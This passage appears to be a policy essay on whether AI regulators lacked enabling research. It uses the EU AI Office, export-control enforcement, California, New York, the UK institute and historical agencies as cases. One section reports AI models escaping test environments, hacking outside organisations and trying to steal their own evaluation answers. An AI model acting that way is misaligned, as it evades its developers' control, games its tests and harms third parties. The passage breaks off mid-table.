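It is only one paper, though, and much of it estimates smuggling rather than examining how the bureau works. Its staffing figures come from public sources, whereas GAO had access to the bureau's own data. It also addresses a rule that was already in force and had visible failures, which is when a hurried funder has most reason to study enforcement. The critic could still be right about research that should begin before an agency exists.

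The CSIS study contains a better argument against blaming urgency. According to the study, nearly all debate about export controls was over "whether and when to apply" them, and very little was over how to enforce them. Export controls are much older than concern about short AI timelines, and most people in that debate were worried about Russia and China. If people in a whole field of security policy neglected enforcement for other reasons, those working on AI policy might have done the same without any pressure from safety funders.

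Advocates supported by those funders have also defended the bureau. In March 2025 the White House budget office moved to block about $20 million of its funding, more than a tenth of its budget. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the cut.

The bureau later requested $303 million for 2026. Congress gave it $235 million, $44 million more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The spending bill became law in January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The $44 million was about 39% of the increase the bureau had requested. It almost exactly matches the increase CSIS recommended in 2022, but that may well be a coincidence.

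More money and research may not be enough if officials choose not to act. Some former Commerce Department officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling (CBS News, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026).

The bureau's job is also still growing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department restricted chip sales to certain foreign data centres and required licences for five more countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The scandal led to a rule within the kind of short policy window that funders describe, but staff still have to process the licences.

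CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that the bureau's penalties are rising while government training for exporters has slowed. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes ways to keep compliance manageable for companies under this approach. Large penalties may deter smugglers, but a company that misunderstands the rules may need training more than a fine. Researchers could compare violations before and after the change to see which approach works better.

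### From a test result to evidence

An agency also needs evidence that will survive a challenge. The bureau needs more than suspicion to put a foreign company on its list of restricted buyers. According to CSIS, analysts must, for example, document the company's links to a foreign military, examine its technology and past licences, and consider whether it could buy the same goods elsewhere, a process that takes weeks or months.

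Regulators need a similar way to turn evaluations of AI models into decisions, and regulatory science is supposed to provide it. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 10% of the time. An inspector runs the test 20 times and the model succeeds three times, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the model's true success rate could easily be below the limit. With 30 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 11% to 21%, and the agency has a much better case.

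Statistics alone cannot show whether an agency should act on a test result. A model might succeed in a test and be harmless in practice, or fail because the tester gave it poor instructions. The company might also have changed the model since the test. The agency needs to know what the test predicts about real harm, how much the result depends on the tester, and when a change to the model makes the result invalid.

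Research from 2025 and 2026 describes this gap more than it explains how to close it. Hadfield criticizes red-teaming, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's research agenda on auditing mainly sets out questions for others to answer. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the EU's AI Act depends partly on technical standards that are still incomplete.

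Some technical measures produce much simpler evidence. Grunewald and Fist suggested that chips include software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. The bureau could make regular proof a condition of an export licence, and inspectors could then investigate the specific chip and company behind any missing report. Whether a chip is in China has a clear answer, though the method would still have to resist tampering.

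### Rules and capacity in other countries

Comparisons between countries could show which kinds of regulator work best, but so far they mostly compare policy documents. Prabhakar and colleagues developed a framework for assessing AI policy in China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It covers all of each government's official policies, because a country may rely on several laws and voluntary guidelines. Scorers must tie each judgment to a specific provision and record what evidence is missing.

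The framework assesses whether the responsible institutions are in a position to carry out their commitments, so it covers capacity more fully than a list of laws would. But it assesses only what governments have documented, and it explicitly does not estimate enforcement success. A government could score well by promising a well-funded inspectorate before hiring anyone. The framework also treats computing power and the supply of AI workers as background and leaves them out of the score. This avoids rewarding a country for being rich, but it also means that a high score does not show whether a regulator can find enough engineers.

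Staffing is especially hard to compare because regulators need lawyers, auditors and industry specialists as well as AI engineers, and national sources define AI jobs differently. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore did not combine the workforce estimates into a ranking. The earlier survey of twenty middle powers counted the bodies that govern general-purpose AI, but that count does not show how many inspectors each body has.

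A law can also be weak by design. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies, and more inspectors would not change that. The EU imposes stronger legal duties but divides enforcement among the Commission, its AI Office and national authorities, so enforcement depends on how well they coordinate and whether each has enough staff.

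The best-documented examples of laws without the means to enforce them come from the United States, one of the richest countries in the comparison. In 2020 the government moved control of some firearms exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to CSIS, none of the supporting staff or money moved with it. By the time of its 2023 budget request, the Commerce bureau responsible had identified more than $53 million in unfunded responsibilities from recent laws and executive orders.

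## What the first AI regulators lacked

The first AI regulators can help show whether missing research did harm, although there are few. The European Union has a regulator with real powers over frontier AI. California's legislature proposed one but dropped it, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The United Kingdom has a large institute that tests models but cannot regulate.

### Hiring for the EU AI Office

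The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and another for general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the second set. The Act caps fines and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but it did not settle how many people the Office would employ, what it would pay them or how they should judge a company's safety report.

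The European AI Office's total headcount overstates its capacity to enforce rules. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units. Judging by their names, only two of the units, regulation and compliance and AI safety, deal mainly with rules. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for social good.

Reports of the safety unit's size differ slightly. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a reply to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 people, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. The Office has since sent questions to more than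 30 AI companies, so by either count it has little more than one safety specialist per company.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. In May 2026, Voss and four colleagues from other parties warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. A workload study like the one the US export-control bureau did in 2016 would give both sides a firmer estimate of the staff needed.

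The reasons for slow hiring are better documented than the number of staff a regulator needs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, describes advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. EU staff pay little tax, but the pay scales are rigid. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office faced informal pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states. Many of the few Europeans with the right skills had moved to the United States or to cities other than Brussels.

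Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025, as was the post of head of the safety unit. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as scientific adviser. The Office did attract some strong specialists early on, including people from Google, RAND and the UK's AI institute.

Better research would probably not have solved the pay problem, because the Commission heard about it early. When the Office was just over 100 days old, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, pointed out that both senior posts were vacant and that the British and American institutes had made experience at frontier AI companies a hiring priority. LawAI had also advised the European Parliament on building up the Office.

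The critic could reply that this advice came too late, and that a study published in 2021, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, might have persuaded them to exempt the Office from ordinary pay scales. That is possible, but they would still have had to make the political decision to pay some officials much more than others.

### Twenty-seven sets of national authorities

The Act left much of the remaining enforcement to the member states. By 2 August 2025 each had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the firms that certify certain high-risk systems. Governments had wide discretion over how to divide these jobs. Cyprus gave both to its communications commissioner, while Ireland spread market surveillance across 15 existing bodies.

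Most EU countries were late in naming their AI authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how governments chose these authorities, found the majority behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, counted nine countries that had named both authorities by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had named neither.

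These counts don't show whether an authority has any staff, and even the appointments can be disputed. The Future of Life Institute includes Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 names its digital government agency. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a 6 August report in the Danish newspaper B.T., stated that the country had not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Both accounts could be right if the Danish law covers only some of the Act's rules.

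A few governments had done the kind of research the critic wants. A Latvian ministry published a report on implementing the Act that suggested dividing market surveillance among 12 to 14 bodies. Two Dutch regulators published recommendations on how supervisors should work together. In Norway, which is outside the EU but preparing to adopt the Act, the public management agency produced an extensive report on possible structures in June 2024. By June 2026 none of the three countries had finished naming its authorities, although Norway had no EU deadline to meet. The countries that finished early may have done studies too, so these cases show only that research is not enough to produce a regulator on time.

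Legislation was often the slow step. Germany's cabinet adopted a draft law in February 2026, and both chambers of parliament then had to consider it. Poland chose to create a new commission, and its lower house passed the necessary bill only on 11 June 2026. By contrast, all 27 countries had identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, which mainly required listing existing organisations.

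Until a country has a notifying authority, nobody there can approve the firms that certify high-risk systems, the head of a trade association for such firms told Euronews (2025). A late appointment may therefore leave a manufacturer with nowhere to get the certificate it needs, even if its product is safe.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Council, where national governments vote on EU law, approved it on 29 June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

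Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* blames institutional failure. The two bodies writing technical standards for the Act missed their 2025 deadline, and many governments had not named their authorities. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, though it had already proposed the delay by then. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also links the proposal to delays in finishing standards and naming authorities.

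Politics also contributed to the delay. The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The late standards gave the Commission a practical reason for a delay that many companies wanted anyway.

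The standards are Europe's best example of harm caused by a lack of knowledge. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard has to turn that into something a company can test. For software that ranks job applicants, someone must decide which errors count, how many are too many, and whose applications belong in the test. These are questions of regulatory science, and researchers could have started on them years before the Act passed.

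However, urgency among AI safety funders probably did not cause this gap. Software that ranks job applicants poses little risk of catastrophe, so funders worried about catastrophic risk would have had little reason to fund standards for it, even with decades to spare. Standards committees also work slowly even when the science is settled, because companies, governments and other groups have to agree on a text.

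### Enforcement powers from August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year and depended on cooperation in the meantime. The EU sought access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, according to The Next Web. More staff might have helped the Office negotiate or use the access once it came, but the main obstacle was the Act's timetable, which did not yet allow the Office to compel Anthropic.

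Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can fine a company for refusing to answer a request or blocking an evaluation, even if the company has broken no other rule.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. One told MLex (2026), a legal news service, that the Office cannot restrict AI models' access to the European market and that fines are its strongest enforcement tool. But Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The lawyer also said that, in practice, a restriction may achieve little if people can still reach the model online.

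On 1 June, shortly before the powers began, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control.

The Office moved fairly quickly once it had its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Companies with the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties to manage large-scale risks. A small office can therefore ask good questions, but reading and testing the answers from more than 30 companies will take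 it much longer.

Responsibility for a single product can also be divided. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If a Greek company built a shopping agent on an American model, the AI Office would oversee the model and a Greek authority would oversee the agent, but Greece had not appointed that authority by June 2026.

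*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines this division of authority, the Act's reliance on industry standards and the resources of its enforcers. It argues that overseeing agents takes technical expertise and costly investment that governments are struggling to provide. Two AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped pay for the research, alongside the Israel Science Foundation. Their support is evidence against the claim that research on regulators was completely neglected, but the paper came out about two years after the Act passed.

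### Whether the Act covers a failed test

The Office's first hard case began just before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. A leading member of the European Parliament complained that Brussels had learned of the first breach from a company blog.

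The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

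Formal investigations are now close but have not begun. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal difficulty is an exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. There are at least four ways around this, all of them open to challenge:

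- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape.
- The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble leaves some room for this. It frees companies from the duties on models they use for purely internal processes, but only if the use is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights.
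- One of the models may already have been on sale. MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, whereas The Next Web identifies one of them as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on the European market when it escaped, OpenAI would find the exemption harder to use.
- The escape could be evidence that a company had assessed risks badly, which would be a breach of a separate duty. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested this to Bloomberg, but lawyers doubt that the duty extends to internal research.

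Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging each case separately did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thought the law would need an update if the exemption covered these incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which wants strong enforcement, argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent acts in the real world.

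This is the problem at the AI Office that research could most plausibly have helped with. The general danger was known by 2023, a year before the Act passed, when Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that companies often use frontier models internally before release. But legislators had no worked-out rule for when internal use comes under the regulator's authority. A specialist in administrative law could have checked which of the Act's definitions applied in each of a few scenarios, including one where a model escapes.

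Legislators might not have used the result, since companies and universities had good reasons to want a broad exemption for research. The Office can still publish guidance, and a court may eventually decide. So far the gap has caused uncertainty and perhaps some delay, but it did not cause the escapes, and the Office had no enforcement powers when they happened.

### California's missing division

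California legislators removed a proposed AI regulator from SB 1047 while it was still a bill. The first version, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Developers would have sent the division annual certifications of compliance and reports of safety incidents. The division would have issued guidance, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged fees to cover its costs. That version did not specify how many people the division needed or how they would check a certification.

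In August 2024, the Assembly's appropriations committee adopted amendments that removed the division from Wiener's bill and greatly limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before its model had done any harm. The bill kept a nine-member board, inside the state's Government Operations Agency, that would help decide which models the law covered.

Anthropic had asked for both changes the month before, and Wiener said he had accepted several of the company's proposals. The changes were related, since a body that checks precautions has less to do if the state mostly acts after a disaster. Cost may have mattered too, because appropriations committees consider spending, although the fees would have covered some of the expense. Given the sequence of events, Wiener appears to have given up the regulator in a political bargain to reduce the industry's opposition.

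One of Anthropic's arguments supports the critic, however. The company said there was a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Research could have weakened this objection by giving regulators tests that reliably predicted harm, even if it would not have changed the votes.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three. Research for a regulator can therefore reach a governor within a year if the governor asks for it.

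SB 53 created no new regulator. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An emergency office is used to receiving urgent reports and passing them on, but it needs AI specialists to notice when a company has misdescribed an incident, and the law does not create a team to do this.

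### New York's new office

New York, by contrast, added a dedicated AI office to its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the bill passed the legislature in June 2025. The office came from an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the law that December. The state finalised the amended text in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It will receive reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, make rules and publish an annual report. The department can charge large developers for the office's costs, so the office should depend less on the state budget than an ordinary agency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

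This design borrows from an older regulator, as the critic would recommend. A financial supervisor already knows how to inspect companies and handle their confidential records. In the earlier sample, the only clear grant for research on regulators funded expert discussions of lessons from financial regulation for AI governance. But there is no evidence that those discussions influenced New York, and the department may have been attractive simply because it already existed and could charge fees.

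The office has no enforcement record to judge yet. It will have to compete with AI companies for engineers, much as the EU did, and its fees will help only if it is also allowed to pay higher salaries. Courts or Congress could also take away its powers, and more research on how to run an office would not prevent that. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

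### Britain's institute without powers

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest evidence that a government can build technical capacity before it passes a law. It began in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. Within three months it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

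Transformer's account suggests why. The institute could offer higher pay than ordinary civil-service posts did and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In 2025, at least two people left the EU AI Office to join the institute.

Of these cases, the comparison between Britain and the EU is the closest to an experiment. Both recruited at about the same time, from overlapping groups of specialists, with access to the same published research. Britain had more money, looser pay rules and fewer limits on nationality, and it hired much faster. It also had strong political backing at the start, so the comparison cannot show which advantage mattered most. But it suggests that missing research was not the main reason for the EU's slow start.

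The institute has succeeded without the power to order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. It depends on companies' cooperation, so it has never had to meet a statutory deadline for permits or defend refusing one in court. If Parliament gave it such powers, its engineers could evaluate the models, but it would still need procedures, lawyers and rules of evidence.

### Causes compared

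The table separates the main cause of each result from how missing knowledge may have contributed. These are judgments about a few cases, several of them from the same law, so counting the rows would prove little. Nobody can observe how the same regulator would have performed with better research. The lack of research may also have had effects that nobody recorded. For example, legislators may never have seen a better design.

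| Case | What the law left undecided | What happened | Main cause | Part played by missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring at the EU AI Office | Staff numbers and pay | Slow recruitment, with senior posts long empty | Pay rules and procedure | Small, because advice came early |
| EU national authorities | Which bodies each country would use | Nine of 27 countries had named both authorities by June 2026 | Time and national politics | Small, because some countries had studies and were still late |
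| EU high-risk rules | The technical standards | Delays of a year or more | Late standards and political pressure | Substantial, but mostly outside safety funders' interests |
| EU access to models before August 2026 | Nothing important, since the Act set the date | Months of negotiation over Mythos | No legal power yet | Small |
| Escaped models in the EU | When internal testing falls under the Act | Requests for information, with investigations possible | An unclear exemption | Possibly substantial |
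| California's Frontier Model Division | Staffing and how to check certifications | Removed from the bill in August 2024 | Political support | Some, because immature safety science helped its opponents |
| New York's AI office | Staffing and methods of inspection | Law takes effect in January 2027 | Too early to judge | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Regulatory powers, since no law grants any | Fast hiring of technical staff | Money, flexible pay and political support | Small for testing, unknown for enforcement |

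## Whether the research could have waited

Someone defending the funders could concede that they neglected research on regulators but argue that they lost little by leaving it until later. That argument holds if legislators and officials can learn most of what they need after a law passes.

### The case for waiting

Before a law passes, nobody knows which regulator to study. Suppose that when a bill proposed a Frontier Model Division for California in February 2024, a foundation had commissioned a three-year study of how to staff it. Legislators removed the division from the bill six months later, so most of the study would have been wasted. Researchers who start after the vote know which agency is responsible and what powers it has, and they can interview its staff.

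They also usually have some time, because laws like these rarely take full effect at once. The delay was two years for the EU AI Office's enforcement powers and is about a year for New York's law. A one-year study of inspection methods would fit into either period.

Early designs can also go out of date. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the model of product safety law and concentrated on how people would use each AI system. Hadfield recounts that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to major last-minute revisions, because a general-purpose model has almost limitless uses. A good 2021 study on inspecting AI hiring software would be of little use to an office that now supervises frontier models. Even in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulators to use.

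Green-Lowe argues for waiting on political grounds. He thinks a mediocre policy will probably pass if it has a strong coalition behind it and AI is all over the news, while an excellent policy with weak support in a quiet month will probably fail. He also thinks almost any AI safety law would be better than none, and that officials could keep it current. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, for example, included an office to rewrite the technical thresholds as AI changed. On this view, money spent perfecting a design does little good until someone has the votes to pass it.

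The 2026 essay on political will adds that governments can build institutions quickly once they want to. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The essay notes that countries that had recently been at war built the agency in four years.

### How long the nuclear agency took

Four years is about right for the IAEA's legal founding. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, 81 countries approved its Statute in October 1956, and the Statute came into force in July 1957, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016).

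But the IAEA's founders had earlier work to draw on. Nuclear scientists had called for international control as early as 1944, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the Statute, wrote that many of Eisenhower's ideas had earlier roots and that the drafters used precedents from other organisations. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, he wrote that by 1958 politics had already made it impracticable for the agency to begin some of its main tasks.

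Inspections took longer to organise. Fischer (2007) dates the first agreement on safeguards, the agency's term for its checks, to January 1959. The agreement covered one small Japanese reactor. In 1961 the agency's Board approved a general system that required inspectors to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government could choose the inspectors' airport and route and send officials with them everywhere.

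In 1971 the Board approved a broader system for countries that had joined the new Non-Proliferation Treaty and given up nuclear weapons. Inspectors could normally visit only agreed points inside plants that the government had declared. Fischer writes that these limits "proved crucial". The agency fundamentally reviewed the 1971 system only after the world learned in 1991 that Iraq had been running a large weapons programme that the inspections had missed.

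More research before 1957 would probably not have prevented this. The Board accepted weak inspections in 1961 to win over reluctant members, and in 1971 because West Germany, Japan and others feared industrial espionage. Practical experience also helped, because the long argument over the Japanese reactor gave supporters of a standard system their best evidence, and the countries that negotiated the treaty had a tested system to build on. So the IAEA's history supports the essay's view that political will matters most, and Green-Lowe's that officials can improve a system as they go. But officials corrected the most important weakness only after 20 years and a serious failure.

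The agency's founding document has also been hard to change. Members have amended it three times, but a change they approved in 1999, to enlarge the Board from 35 countries to 43, is still not in force, according to IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. Two-thirds of the members, or 120 countries, must accept it, and 68 had done so by June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A national legislature can change its own laws much more easily.

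Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when things were going well, and gave it a larger role after failures such as the Chernobyl accident. An AI regulator might also get better powers after an accident, but that would do little to reassure funders whose main concern is preventing a catastrophe.

### What a statute fixes

American chemicals law is a clearer example of a design choice that could not wait. In 1976 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. However, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that the agency had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could make companies provide data about it.

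About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews. Thirty years after the law passed, the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of them, a GAO director told the Senate in *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006).

The law also made the EPA's decisions hard to defend in court. In 1989 the agency issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in 1991 because it lacked "substantial evidence". Between 1976 and 2009, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals, according to GAO.

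People who studied the law identified these problems long before Congress fixed them. In a 1994 report requested by committee leaders in both chambers, GAO examined how to make the law more effective. Congress overhauled it only in 2016, partly in response to long-standing concerns about the EPA's authority, according to Yen and Bowers's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021). The overhaul gave the agency its first enforceable deadlines and dedicated money from industry fees, according to *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Toxic-Free Future.

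This does not prove that better research in the early 1970s would have produced a better law. Legislators may have understood the burden they were placing on the EPA and accepted it to get any law passed. But once the burden was in the statute, good research could not remove it for decades.

The EPA's later problems were the kind an agency can fix itself. In 2023 GAO found that gaps in workforce planning had contributed to missed deadlines after the overhaul, according to a law firm's summary, Bergeson & Campbell's *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA’s Missed TSCA Deadlines* (2023). An agency can write a better staffing plan without asking Congress, although it may need Congress to pay for the staff.

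The same division applies to an AI regulator:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Can the choice wait until the law has passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information | Legislature | No. Without it, the agency may be unable to gather evidence that it needs more power |
| Pay and hiring rules | Legislature, or existing civil-service law | No. They affect the first people the agency hires |
| Source of funding | Legislature | Mostly no. An agency cannot usually charge fees without permission |
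| Penalties | Legislature sets the maximum, agency or court the amount | The maximum cannot, but the method for setting each fine can |
| Court review | Legislature and courts | No. It determines how much evidence each decision needs |
| Which models the rules cover | Either | Yes, if the law lets the agency change the threshold |
| Guidance and inspection schedules | Agency | Yes |
| Test methods | Agency or standards bodies | Yes, but the research may have to start earlier |

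Drafters can move some choices from one group to the other. If a bill fixes a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and gives nobody the power to change it, the number becomes as hard to revise as a penalty. Hadfield and her co-authors expected their proposed registry's threshold to change. They suggested starting just above the largest model available in 2023, because governments could no longer see what companies were building beyond that point. A legislature could adopt that approach without knowing where the threshold should be in five years.

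The case for waiting does not account for test methods. An agency can choose its tests after the law passes, but someone must have developed them by then, as the EU's late standards for high-risk AI showed. Waiting to choose them therefore works only if the research is quick or has already begun.

Choices that belong in the statute can arise with little warning. Anyone with evidence on how to fund or staff New York's AI office had about six months to present it, between the bill's passage and the governor's signature, and most new research takes longer than that.

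### How long agency designs last

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) measured how long the structures of US agencies last by tracking 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, the government had abolished or substantially reorganised 250 of them, or 59%. The median lifespan in the data was ten years.

Some agency designs lasted much longer than others, so the eventual restructuring of most agencies is a weaker argument for waiting than it first appears. Lewis estimated that an agency created by statute was 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive for 50 years than one created by executive action. With other factors held constant, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of lasting that long, compared with 25% for other agencies. A new AI regulator would probably be a regulatory agency created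 by statute, which would put it in both of the longer-lasting groups.

Agencies also lasted longer if Congress had protected them from the president, for instance by giving their leaders fixed terms or requiring a balance between the parties. Lewis thinks one reason is that such agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. He had no measure of each agency's policies, so he assumed this link. His estimates account for an agency's function and size and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began, so the pattern is unlikely to be due only to large agencies surviving.

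Other ways of counting produce different results. In an earlier article, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis reported that 62% of agencies had ended and named political turnover as a main cause. Herbert Kaufman, whose work Lewis discusses, had found that only about 15% of a group of agencies from 1923 had disappeared. Lewis considers Kaufman's overall sample biased because it left out agencies that began after 1923 and closed before 1973.

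Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of an agency. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has really ended if its former staff do the same work under a new legal name. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. Lewis counts those as four endings, although federal drug enforcement grew stronger.

None of these studies tracks individual powers, pay rules or penalties, which matter most here. An agency can keep its name for 50 years while Congress rewrites its powers, or keep all its powers after losing its name. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, come closer by studying major laws. Congress leaves some of these laws unchanged but soon strengthens or weakens others. They argue that this depends partly on political conditions when the law passed, including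 how far apart the House and Senate were.

Legislators sometimes reopen AI laws quickly. The EU postponed its high-risk rules less than two years after the AI Act came into force. But that change gave companies more time, and a regulator that asks for stronger powers may not get them once the whole law is open to negotiation.

The evidence therefore shows that designs often persist, but not that any particular mistake will. A ten-year median leaves time for correction if one expects decades of gradual progress in AI, but a funder who expects the decisive events within five years should treat a ten-year mistake as permanent. Short timelines make slow research look useless, but they also make errors in the first law more serious.

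### A worked example

A simple model can show when research is worth starting before a law passes. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a law to create an AI regulator has a 15% chance of passing each year for six years, or until it passes. With the same money, a funder can pay for either a three-year study of the choices the statute will lock in or advocacy that raises the yearly chance of passage to 20%. The law is worth 1 if the study is finished before it passes and 0.7 if not, so research affects 30% of its value.

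The study helps only if the law passes in year four, five or six. The chance that the law doesn't pass in the first three years is 0.85³ = 0.614. If it hasn't passed by then, the chance that it passes in the next three is 1 − 0.614 = 0.386. The chance that the law passes in those three years, after the study is ready, is therefore 0.614 × 0.386 = 0.237, so the study adds 0.237 × 0.3 = 0.071 of the law's full value.

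Advocacy takes effect in the first year. It raises the chance that the law passes within six years from 1 − 0.85⁶ = 0.623 to 1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.738, an increase of 0.115. Without the study, a law that passes is worth only 0.7, so advocacy adds 0.115 × 0.7 = 0.081, slightly more than the research adds.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Value added by research | Value added by advocacy |
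|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.071 | 0.081 |
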